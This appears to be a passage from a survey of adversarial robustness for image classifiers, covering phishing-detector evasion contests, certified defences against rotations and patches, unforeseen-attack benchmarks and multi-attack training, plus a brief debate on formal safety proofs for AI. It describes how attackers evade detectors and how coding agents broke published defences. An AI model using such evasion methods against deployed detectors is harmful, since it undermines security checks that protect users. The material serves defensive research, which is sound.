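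Even when attackers can make unlimited attempts, the number they make is a poor measure of the effort involved. In a 2021 competition, contestants had to change the code of ten phishing pages, without changing the pages' appearance, so that seven detectors would accept them. Four teams succeeded with every page against every detector. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, needed the fewest attempts, 320, but made their last submission after 42 days, some of which they spent waiting to see how their rivals did. A contestant working alone had finished after 12 days with 608 attempts. The fourth team made 9,982 attempts, probably by automating the work. The detectors in this contest analyzed web code, not images, but the winners relied on expert knowledge of HTML, which fits the pattern of the phishing pages.

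White-box tests remain useful as a worst case, but they are a poor estimate of how often a typical attacker would succeed.

### Attacks that leave no record

Few cases are documented. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of more than 1,600 AI failures for "evasion" and "adversarial machine learning" and got two and six results, respectively. These low counts could mean that such attacks are rare, or that victims seldom recognise or report them. An attack that works perfectly triggers no alert, and the field studies cover only attacks that came to light because a detector was uncertain, an employee was suspicious or a researcher had a better filter.

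Attackers may also use simple methods only because those are enough. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), a paper by professional testers, reports that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better, including against many vision models. If detectors could handle blurred and missing logos, phishers would have more reason to try something harder. Attackers' current methods are therefore a good guide to which weaknesses to fix first, but a poor guide to what attackers would do after those fixes.

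Harder attacks are probably getting easier to carry out. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that the hard part is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no telltale pattern, rather than computing an adversarial example. Phishers already have simple tools of this kind. Some phishing kits automatically vary a page's layout, backgrounds, logos and colours, according to *Visual obfuscation*, a page from the security vendor Push Security. AI coding agents are now good at writing this sort of software, and in the AutoAdvExBench tests of 2025 they could already break some published defences on their own. None of the field studies documents a criminal using an agent this way, but most of their data come from 2023 or earlier, before agents could do this work well.

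## Can certificates cover rotations, patches and generated variations?

A certificate can cover a rotation if it limits the angle instead of the distance between pixel values. Let φ(x, α) be the image x after a change with parameter α, such as a rotation by α degrees. The certificate then proves that

$$f(\varphi(x, \alpha)) = f(x) \quad \text{for every } \alpha \in S$$

where S might be all angles from −30° to 30°. These images form a thin curve through the space of images, but the curve extends far beyond any norm ball that a classifier can certify. Testing the classifier on a grid of angles is not enough for a proof either, because it leaves out the angles in between.

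### Straight lines around a curve

The computer fills each pixel of a rotated image by finding the matching point in the original. That point usually falls between pixels, so the computer blends the four nearest values (bilinear interpolation). As the angle grows, the point moves along an arc from one group of four pixels to the next, and the rotated pixel's value follows an irregular curve. Every pixel has a different curve, and a verifier such as CROWN needs simple bounds on all of them.

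The simplest bound is an interval for each pixel. It is very loose because it allows one pixel to have its value at −30° while its neighbour has its value at 30°. Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead enclose each curve between two straight lines that depend on the angle, so the verifier can take into account that all pixels turn together. Their system, DeepG, finds the lower line in three steps, shown here for one pixel of a digit and angles φ from 0 to 0.79 radians (45°):

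1. Sample some angles. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the pixel's value is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The line that fits most closely below these points is 1.07 − 0.90φ.
2. Bound how far this line rises above the curve between the samples. The gap can't change faster than a known rate L, so on a stretch of width w it is at most its value in the middle plus Lw/2. DeepG keeps splitting the stretch with the highest bound until the result is precise enough. Here the line is at most 0.10 too high.
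3. Lower the line by that amount, to 0.97 − 0.90φ. It now lies below the whole curve.

The upper line works the same way. DeepG also splits a wide range of angles into short intervals, where the curves are closer to straight.

For rotations of up to 30° in either direction, DeepG certified 87.8% of the MNIST digits that the network classified correctly, compared with 7.1% for interval bounds. On CIFAR-10, for rotations of up to 10°, DeepG certified 87.8% of the correctly classified images, compared with 28.4% for interval bounds. The CIFAR-10 network classified only 71.2% of unaltered images correctly, so DeepG certified about 62.5% of all images.

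Training against norm-bounded changes helps certify networks against geometric changes, even though it barely protected CIFAR-10 networks against a grid search over rotations and shifts. For shifts of up to two pixels on MNIST, DeepG certified 46.5% of images with a network trained on shifted digits and 77.0% when the training also included PGD attacks. Balunović and colleagues explain that the verifier handles the gap between DeepG's lower and upper linear bounds on each pixel as if it were pixel noise.

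*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) speeds up DeepG by replacing its repeated searches with fixed formulas that a graphics card can evaluate for all pixels at once. The new version, Super-DeepG, certified 98% of 100 MNIST digits for rotations of up to ±30°, taking 0.40 seconds per digit. DeepG took 211 seconds, though it ran on an ordinary processor. The speed also makes it practical to split the range of angles into shorter pieces. With pieces of 6° instead of 1°, the certified share was only 86%. The team, from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, wants to verify networks that find the runway for a landing aircraft, where the picture can be tilted without any attacker.

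### Adding noise to the parameter

Randomized smoothing can also certify transformations. Li, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *TSS*, distinguish changes that add up from changes that don't. Brightness adds up, because raising every value by 0.1 and then by 0.2 is the same as raising it by 0.3. The defender can therefore classify many copies of the image with random brightness shifts, and the Gaussian smoothing theorem applies to the shift b instead of the pixels. The label is constant for

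$$|b| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

With σ = 0.4, a label that wins 84% of the votes is certified for any shift of up to 0.4. On an ImageNet photograph, a shift of 0.4 is an ℓ2 change of about 155, some 50 times the radii that pixel noise can certify. TSS certified 70.0% of ImageNet test images for this range, only 2.2 percentage points below its 72.2% accuracy on unaltered images. An undefended network's accuracy fell from 74.4% to 18.4% under attack.

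The proof assumes that pixel values can go above 1. Image files clip them at 1, so shifts that pass this limit no longer add up exactly. For example, raising a value of 0.8 by 0.4 and then lowering it by 0.4 gives 0.6 instead of 0.8.

Rotations don't add up either. Because of the interpolation, turning a picture by 15° twice gives a slightly different result from turning it by 30° once. For rotation, TSS therefore goes back to adding noise to the pixels. It rotates the image to N sampled angles αᵢ and uses ordinary smoothing to find a certified ℓ2 radius around each result. If every rotation in between lies inside one of these balls, the label is the same for the whole range. The condition is

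$$\max_{\alpha \in S}\; \min_i\; \|\varphi(x,\alpha) - \varphi(x,\alpha_i)\|_2 \;<\; R$$

where R is the smallest of the certified radii.

The left-hand side is again a maximum over infinitely many angles. TSS bounds it by measuring the distance at a second, finer set of angles and bounding how fast the distance can change between them. Measuring the distance between two pictures takes little compute, whereas each smoothing certificate takes up to 10,000 runs of the network. In one CIFAR-10 setting, TSS needed certificates at 556 angles but measured distances at about 200 times as many.

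The table gives certified accuracy for rotation, as a percentage of all test images. Li and colleagues ran DeepG themselves for the ±30° comparison.

| Data set | Angles | DeepG or Super-DeepG | TSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ±30° | 98.0 | – |
| MNIST | ±50° | – | 97.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 65.0 | 70.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ±30° | 10.6 | 63.6 |
| TinyImageNet | ±5° | 18.0 | – |
| ImageNet | ±30° | – | 30.4 |

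Small differences between these figures mean little, because the networks differ and most of the figures come from only 100 images for the deterministic methods and 500 for TSS.

The ImageNet result is less useful than it looks, because TSS provides a proof but almost no measured improvement under attack, and it lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs by 28 points. Under the strongest rotation attack, TSS kept 37.8% accuracy, compared with 37.0% for an undefended network. On unaltered photographs, TSS was 46.2% accurate and the undefended network 74.4%.

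Some earlier results also guaranteed less than the word "certified" suggests. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) reported certificates for rotations of ±30° on half the inputs from Restricted ImageNet, which has only a few broad classes. According to Li and colleagues, the method reached 16% on the full ImageNet, and only against angles drawn at random rather than chosen by an attacker.

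### Rotation combined with another change

A rotation certificate no longer applies if the attacker also changes something else. A second certificate for small ℓ2 changes doesn't help, because it covers only images close to the unrotated one, and the rotated image is far from it in ℓ2 distance. The defender needs a single certificate that covers rotation combined with the other change.

TSS can provide one if the extra change is small. If every rotation lies within a distance M of a sampled one, the same balls also cover an additional change δ as long as M + ‖δ‖₂ is less than R. Li and colleagues extended this to brightness as well. These are their CIFAR-10 results, in per cent:

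| Permitted changes | TSS, certified | TSS, attacked | Undefended, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation ±30° | 63.6 | 69.4 | 21.4 |
| Rotation, brightness ±20% | 61.4 | 68.2 | 9.0 |
| Rotation, brightness ±20%, ℓ2 change of 0.05 | 55.2 | 64.0 | 0.4 |

The last column shows why combinations matter. An ℓ2 change of 0.05 is a tenth of the usual CIFAR-10 radius, but combined with the other two changes it reduced the undefended network's accuracy to almost zero.

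Li and colleagues added the ℓ2 allowance to represent an attacker who rotates the image imprecisely, but it is too small to cover even the rounding that occurs when a rotated image is saved. Rotation produces fractional brightness values, which an ordinary image file rounds to whole steps. If the rounding errors are evenly spread, they add up to an ℓ2 change of about 0.06 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on ImageNet. Rounding is unlikely to change many labels, and the balls may be larger than the certificate needs, but the stated certificate doesn't cover the saved file. The certificate also assumes a particular interpolation method and a black border outside the largest circle that fits in the picture.

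DeepG can also certify combinations of transformations, with a similar drawback. On MNIST, it certified 87.8% of correctly classified digits for rotations of ±30° but only 34.0% for a combination of 5° of rotation, 5% scaling and slight changes in contrast and brightness. Random attacks found no errors in either case, so the drop may mostly reflect looser bounds.

### Patches

Adversarial patches need a different approach because the attacker can put anything inside a small area. For example, a 32×32-pixel patch covers about 2% of a 224×224 photograph.

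*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) defends against patches by covering parts of the image until the patch is hidden. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so at least one mask must cover it completely wherever it lies. If the patch is at most p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide (*PatchCURE*, 2023). For a 32-pixel patch, a six-by-six grid of 64-pixel-wide masks that start 33 pixels apart meets this condition.

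The classifier then works in two rounds:

1. Cover the image with each mask in turn and classify the results. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. If they disagree, take each mask that led to a minority label and add every mask in the set to it as a second mask. If all of these two-mask images get the same minority label, return it. If no minority label passes this test, return the majority label.

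To certify a labelled test image, the defender checks that the network gives the correct label under every pair of masks. With 36 masks, that takes 666 runs of the network, 630 for the pairs and 36 for the single masks.

This check is enough to rule out every patch. Once a mask hides the patch, the attacked image is identical to the clean image with the same mask, which the network is known to label correctly with or without a second mask. So at least one label in the first round is correct, and if all the labels agree, all are correct. If they disagree, a correct minority label always passes the second round, while a wrong one fails because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. If the majority label is correct, every minority label therefore fails and the classifier returns the majority label.

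PatchCleanser works with any network, since it only changes the input. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) notes that the network's training includes images with blanked-out squares, to help it classify masked images. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser had 83.9% accuracy on clean images and 62.1% certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the image. Earlier certified patch defences were at most about 55% accurate even on clean images. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to images with several labels, still called PatchCleanser the state of the art for single-label classification.

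This is a far better tradeoff than rotation certificates offer on ImageNet, but it depends on the defender's estimate of the patch size, because a patch slightly wider than the estimate can be too big for any mask to cover fully. Xiang and colleagues also analyse attacks with two separate patches, which require a larger set of masks. The proof assumes that everything outside the patch is unchanged, so it doesn't apply if the attacker also adds faint noise to the rest of the image.

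### Moving brightness

*Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gives a certificate for the Wasserstein distance. It describes a change to an image as a list of flows, each the amount of brightness that moves from one pixel to its neighbour. If distances between pixels are counted in horizontal and vertical steps, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest total flow that turns one image into the other. This total is an ℓ1 norm, for which smoothing already had certificates. The defender therefore adds random noise to the flows, so that whatever one pixel loses its neighbour gains, and takes a vote on the classifier's predictions as usual. The certificate covers small movements of brightness but not a change in the total amount, such as making the whole picture lighter.

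### Changes that a network has learned

Many realistic image changes, unlike rotation, have no exact formula. *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) trains a second network to imitate such changes, including zoom blur and pixelation. The network encodes the image and the strength of the change separately and adds the two codes together, which gives the defender a place to add noise and apply a smoothing theorem. The resulting certificate covers the imitation, and it carries over to the real change only if the imitation is accurate enough. Hao and colleagues bound the effect of the imitation error and consider it negligible in practice.

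Wong and Kolter went further in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020), where the examples themselves define the change. They trained a generator g on pairs of images, such as the same scene under two kinds of lighting. For a new image x, the permitted variations are

$$\{\,g(z, x) : \|z\|_2 \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

where z is a short list of numbers, called a latent code, that tells the generator how to vary the image. Smoothing over z can then certify that the label is the same for all these variations. But a real photograph of the scene under new lighting may only resemble something the generator can produce, in which case the certificate doesn't cover it.

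A generator can also offer more meaningful controls, such as switches for concepts like the visible features of a bird. Using such generators, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, certified robustness to shifts of limited length in the latent code and to a limited number of flipped switches. For the switches, the defender flips each one at random with a fixed probability and takes a vote.

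They tested whether concept bottleneck models, which first identify such concepts and then derive the label from them, are more robust than ordinary classifiers. They found no consistent advantage. On a data set of 200 bird species, the ordinary network generally had larger certified radii for shifts in the latent code. On an easier data set with ten classes, both models classified every image correctly after smoothing, so the comparison was not very informative.

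In this experiment, "correctly" only means matching the two models' shared prediction, and Zhang and colleagues tested only generated images on which the models agreed. Flipping concepts can also change what an image shows, since features such as plumage distinguish one bird species from another. A large certified number of flips may therefore mean that the classifier ignores a real difference, which is the same invariance error that large norm balls cause. Zhang and colleagues also warn that results may differ for real images that the generator doesn't produce.

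Some systems instead compute a code from the incoming image and add noise to that code. Khilji and colleagues point out that a certificate for the code covers changes to the image only if there is a proven limit on how far those changes can move the code. Without that limit, a small change in the pixels could move the code outside the certified ball.

### Proofs about AI systems in the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes extending safety proofs to AI systems that act in the world. In this approach, a world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or bounds the probability that it does not. In a rotation certificate, the world model is the formula for rotated images and the specification is that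 the label stays the same.

Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such proofs apply to a model of the world, not the world itself. The most serious threats involve biology and human behaviour, and nobody has detailed enough models of these or the measurements to feed into them. Harm is also much harder to specify formally than a changed label.

Nora Ammann, another co-author of the proposal, replied to critics in 2025 that the approach does not need a complete model of the world. Developers can model one task at a time, allow generously for what they don't know, and accept a bound on the risk instead of certainty.

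Engineers design bridges and aircraft with an allowance for error, which is reasonable for systems with a narrow task and well-understood physics. This works only if the allowance is large enough. In TSS, the allowance for imprecise rotation was too small to cover the rounding in an image file, and the effects of an AI system on people are far harder to bound.

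## Can a classifier resist attacks its designers did not foresee?

Training a classifier against one kind of attack often helps against similar attacks but much less against unfamiliar ones. Certificates and adversarial training both require designers to describe the attack in advance, so an attacker can look for an attack the description leaves out.

Researchers study this by training a classifier against some attacks and measuring its accuracy against others that were held out, as Gilmer and colleagues had recommended. The result depends heavily on how similar the two groups are. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) compared a text-message spam filter retrained on two ways of disguising words with a filter trained on all nine ways in the study. The first filter was at most 2.3 percentage points worse on five similar held-out disguises, such as deleting or swapping letters, but 19.8 points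 worse on messages that used look-alike characters.

### The ImageNet-UA benchmark

For images, the broadest test of this kind is ImageNet-UA, which Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* and greatly expanded in 2023. Each of its attacks is a formula A that changes an image x according to a list of numbers δ:

$$x' = A(x, \delta), \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

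The norm limits δ instead of the change in the pixels. In the Snow attack, for example, δ sets the brightness of each snowflake, and PGD searches for the snowfall that most misleads the classifier. Of the other seven main attacks, three overlay wood-like rings, striped noise or coloured polygons. The other four warp the image, pixelate it, shift its colours in horizontal bars, or alter its JPEG-compressed form. The attacker knows the network's parameters, and the defender is not allowed to train on any of the eight attacks. A network's score is its average accuracy across all eight at medium strength.

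The images are still recognisable at this strength. Majority votes of four people, who chose from a list of labels, were right on about 91% of attacked images and 95% of unaltered ones. The networks did far worse (accuracy in per cent):

| Network | Unaltered | ℓ∞ attack, 4/255 | Average of the eight | Worst of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
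| ResNet-50, ℓ∞-trained at 8/255 | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2-trained at 5 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 0.3 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞-trained at 4/255 | 76.8 | 57.1 | 25.8 | 8.1 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large, no adversarial training | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.2 |

Norm-ball training helps, but accuracy inside the ball poorly predicts the average score. ConvNeXt-V2-large has no robustness to ℓ∞ changes, yet it scores almost twice as high as the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50. Among the ResNet-50s, ℓ2 training gives a higher average score than ℓ∞ training, although ℓ∞ is the norm most researchers use.

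Too much ℓ∞ training may reduce robustness to other attacks. In the 2020 version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, increasing the training radius to 8/255 and beyond kept improving robustness to ℓ∞ changes but lowered the average score on other attacks. In the 2023 results, by contrast, raising the radius from 4/255 to 8/255 increased a ResNet-50's average score from 7.9% to 10.0%, but the attacks and the scoring method had also changed.

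More varied training data also helps. On a CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, Kaufmann and colleagues combined ℓ∞ training with PixMix, which blends training images with fractals and other patterns. This raised the average from 37.3% to 45.1% and accuracy on unaltered images from 89.3% to 91.4%. A method designed to defend against several norms, which learns what noise to train on, reached 51.1%. But plain ℓ∞ training on a much larger set of generated images did just as well, at 51.5%.

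### Training against several attacks at once

Adding more attacks to a classifier's training cannot always make it resist all of them. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) constructed a case in which any classifier that resists one kind of change must be vulnerable to another.

In their example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. An input has one strong feature, x₀, which equals y with some high probability and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each equal to yη plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, where η is small. If d = 10,000 and η = 0.02, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the sign of the sum of all d weak features gives the right label 97.7% of the time.

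Now consider two attacks:

- An ℓ∞ attacker with radius 2η takes an input labelled +1 and lowers every weak feature by 0.04. The weak features now average −0.02, as they would for the label −1.
- An ℓ1 attacker with radius 2 takes an input labelled −1 and reverses the sign of its strong feature, which is usually −1 and so usually becomes +1.

Both attacks produce inputs with the same distribution, in which the strong feature usually indicates +1 and the weak ones indicate −1. The correct labels are opposite, so a classifier that is right after one attack is wrong after the other. Any classifier's average error over the two attacks is therefore at least 50%, no better than always answering +1. Tramèr and Boneh prove a nearly identical result for ℓ∞ changes combined with rotations and shifts. They stress that these artificial data are much simpler than photographs, so the theorem doesn't establish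 that the conflict is unavoidable in practice.

Their experiments found a smaller conflict on real images. They trained networks on whichever attack was worst for each image, then tested them against an attacker who could also choose the attack for each image. The first column of figures below gives the lower of two accuracies, each from a network trained and tested on a single attack. If there were no conflict, a jointly trained network could have matched that figure.

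| Attacks | Without a conflict | Joint training, either attack | Joint training, mixed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ or rotation and shift | 91.4% | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ or rotation and shift | 71.0% | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ or ℓ1 | 66.2% | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Training on several attacks together lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 percentage points, but still worked far better than training on one attack. On CIFAR-10, the network trained only on ℓ∞ changes was just 8.7% accurate when the attacker could also choose rotations and shifts.

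The mixed attack in the last column splits the attacker's budget, for example by using half the permitted rotation and half the permitted pixel change. The networks had trained on each attack separately but not on the combination, which lowered accuracy on MNIST by another 21 points. Listing every basic attack is therefore not enough, because the attacker can combine them.

Training on MNIST against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes together gave an even worse result, with only 52% accuracy under attack. The network had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, which stops ℓ∞ changes. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can push a few pixels over the threshold, but PGD misses these changes because it gets no gradient from a black pixel. The network therefore appeared robust to the attacks used in training until Tramèr and Boneh tried attacks that need no gradients.

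### Replacing the norm with a learned distance

Warps, colour shifts and pixel noise that are about equally visible can have very different ℓp norms, so a ball that contained them all would be too large to train on. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi replaced the norm with LPIPS. This distance passes both images through a neural network, collects the rescaled outputs of its layers in a vector φ, and measures how far apart the two vectors are:

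$$d(x, x') = \|\varphi(x) - \varphi(x')\|_2$$

Perceptual adversarial training is ordinary adversarial training that uses this distance to limit the attack. The attack maximises the classifier's loss minus a penalty, λ max(0, d(x, x′) − ε), which is positive only when the changed image is more than ε from the original.

The team tested it on 100 ImageNet classes against five attacks that it had not trained on or, for the other networks, had trained on at most one of: ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes, warps, recolouring and changes to the JPEG code. An image counts in the third column only if the network resists all five:

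| Training | Unaltered | All five attacks | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Perceptual | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

On CIFAR-10, perceptual training reached 21.9% accuracy against four attacks combined. A network trained directly on all four reached 21.4% and took four times as long to train. A version of perceptual training that measured distance with a separate network reached 27.8%, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 71.6%, compared with 84.0% for direct training.

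It is debatable how unforeseen these attacks were. Nearly every image vulnerable to an ℓ2 change or a warp was also vulnerable to the perceptual attack. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) point out in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* that perceptual training already covers much of what the test attacks can do. The advantage of perceptual training almost disappears on ImageNet-UA, which has more varied attacks. For the same 100 classes, Kaufmann and colleagues report an average accuracy of 26.2% for perceptual training and 25.0% for the best ℓ2-trained ResNet-50.

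Another objection is that LPIPS is itself computed by a neural network, which an attacker can try to fool. The attacker could look for a faint change that LPIPS greatly overestimates, which would put it outside the region used in training. The human study is partly reassuring, because LPIPS closely tracked how often people noticed each kind of attack (a correlation of 0.94), and two of the seven kinds had been optimised with LPIPS as their limit. But none of the seven was designed to make LPIPS overestimate a faint change.

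The last column of the table shows that an attacker who stays within the LPIPS limit still defeats the perceptually trained network on almost every image. The training therefore does not protect the network even against the attacks it was designed to resist.

### A bound on the loss under an unseen attack

Dai and colleagues asked when robustness to a known set of changes S guarantees anything about a larger, unknown set T. They split the classifier into a feature extractor h and a final step that turns features into scores. The variation of h over T is the largest distance between the features of any two permitted versions of an image, averaged over images:

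$$V(h,T) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{x_1,\,x_2 \in T(x)} \|h(x_1) - h(x_2)\|_2\right]$$

Let L_S and L_T be the average worst-case losses over the two sets. For each image, the worst change in S and the worst change in T both belong to T, so on average their features differ by at most V(h,T). If the final step has Lipschitz constant σ and the loss has Lipschitz constant ρ, then

$$L_T - L_S \;\le\; \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

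A defender who doesn't know T cannot calculate the right-hand side. The theory therefore assumes that an expansion function s exists, which converts variation over the known set into a limit for the unknown one:

$$V(h,T) \le s\left(V(h,S)\right)$$

It must hold for every feature extractor under consideration, and s must approach zero as its input does. Then reducing the variation over S also reduces the possible damage from T.

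The result depends mainly on this assumption, which can fail. If S contains only the unaltered image, its variation is always zero, whatever the attacker can do with T. Dai and colleagues prove that s exists between ℓp balls when h is linear and satisfies a further condition, but they do not know whether it exists for neural networks. They measured 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 networks and could always draw a fairly flat straight line above the results. This is encouraging for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes, but it is little evidence about attacks nobody has thought of, because those cannot be measured. They also acknowledge that the bound can be too loose to predict the actual loss.

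The theory suggested a useful training method, which penalises variation over the known set. For a CIFAR-10 network trained on ℓ∞ changes, the penalty raised accuracy against a combination of larger norm-bounded changes, warps and recolouring from 2.5% to 12.6%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 82.8% to 72.9%. Adding the penalty to perceptual training worked better, raising accuracy under the perceptual attack from 9.8% to 30.8% without lowering accuracy on unaltered images.

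### Large pretrained models

The best pretrained models now match estimated human accuracy on the unusual photographs of ImageNet-A, but this does not mean they can resist optimised attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues ran their eight attacks with random settings and then with optimised ones. Under random settings, an ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 55.2% accuracy, compared with 43.2% for the ℓ2-trained network. Under optimised settings, the ResNet-50 fell to 1.6% and the ℓ2-trained network to 13.9%. A model can therefore cope well with ordinary snow and blur but fail when an attacker chooses where to put the snowflakes.

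DINOv2, a vision model pretrained on a very large image collection, had the highest ImageNet-UA score in 2023, but that score of 27.7% is probably too high. Under PGD, its accuracy fell only from 16.7% to 14.4% when the ℓ∞ radius grew from 2/255 to 8/255, which suggests that PGD was searching badly. Two stronger attacks from AutoAttack cut the accuracy to 0.0% even at the smallest radius, while a robust ResNet-50 lost only about three points. The ImageNet-UA attacks also rely on PGD, so a better search might lower DINOv2's score there too.

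Vision-language models have the same weakness. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes CLIP as excellent at classifying images without task-specific training but vulnerable to attack, and warns against confusing robustness to shifted data with adversarial robustness. Larger models such as LLaVA share the problem because they use CLIP's image encoder. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) still calls such systems inherently vulnerable to visual attacks.

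Fine-tuning CLIP on adversarial images is a common defence, but Jia and colleagues found that it can make CLIP worse at classifying unusual photographs. Larger models and better pretraining have helped much more clearly with such photographs than with optimised attacks.

### Why success on held-out attacks is not a guarantee

A good score on varied held-out attacks makes it less likely that a defence merely exploits a quirk of its training attack. But the score is an average, and an attacker can choose the strongest attack. The ℓ∞-trained ViT-base averages 25.8% accuracy on ImageNet-UA, but only 8.1% when the attacker uses just coloured polygons. An attacker who can pick the most effective of the eight attacks for each image reduces accuracy at least that far.

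The eight attacks are also not a random sample of what attackers might do, so no confidence interval can extend the result to a ninth attack. Researchers chose them partly because gradient-based optimization works well on them, which excludes attacks such as a grid search over rotations. In computer-network security, *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) reports that four intrusion detectors were 23.5 to 71.8 percentage points better at catching slightly altered versions of known attacks than at catching families of attack left out of their training.

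The attacks in a public benchmark also become less surprising over time. Kaufmann and colleagues provide eleven further attacks for tuning defences, and some resemble the eight in the test. For instance, one of the eleven warps the image into whirlpools, and one of the eight is also a warp. A defender can therefore follow the rules and still tune against an attack much like one in the test, whereas a real attacker can invent one that resembles nothing in either set.
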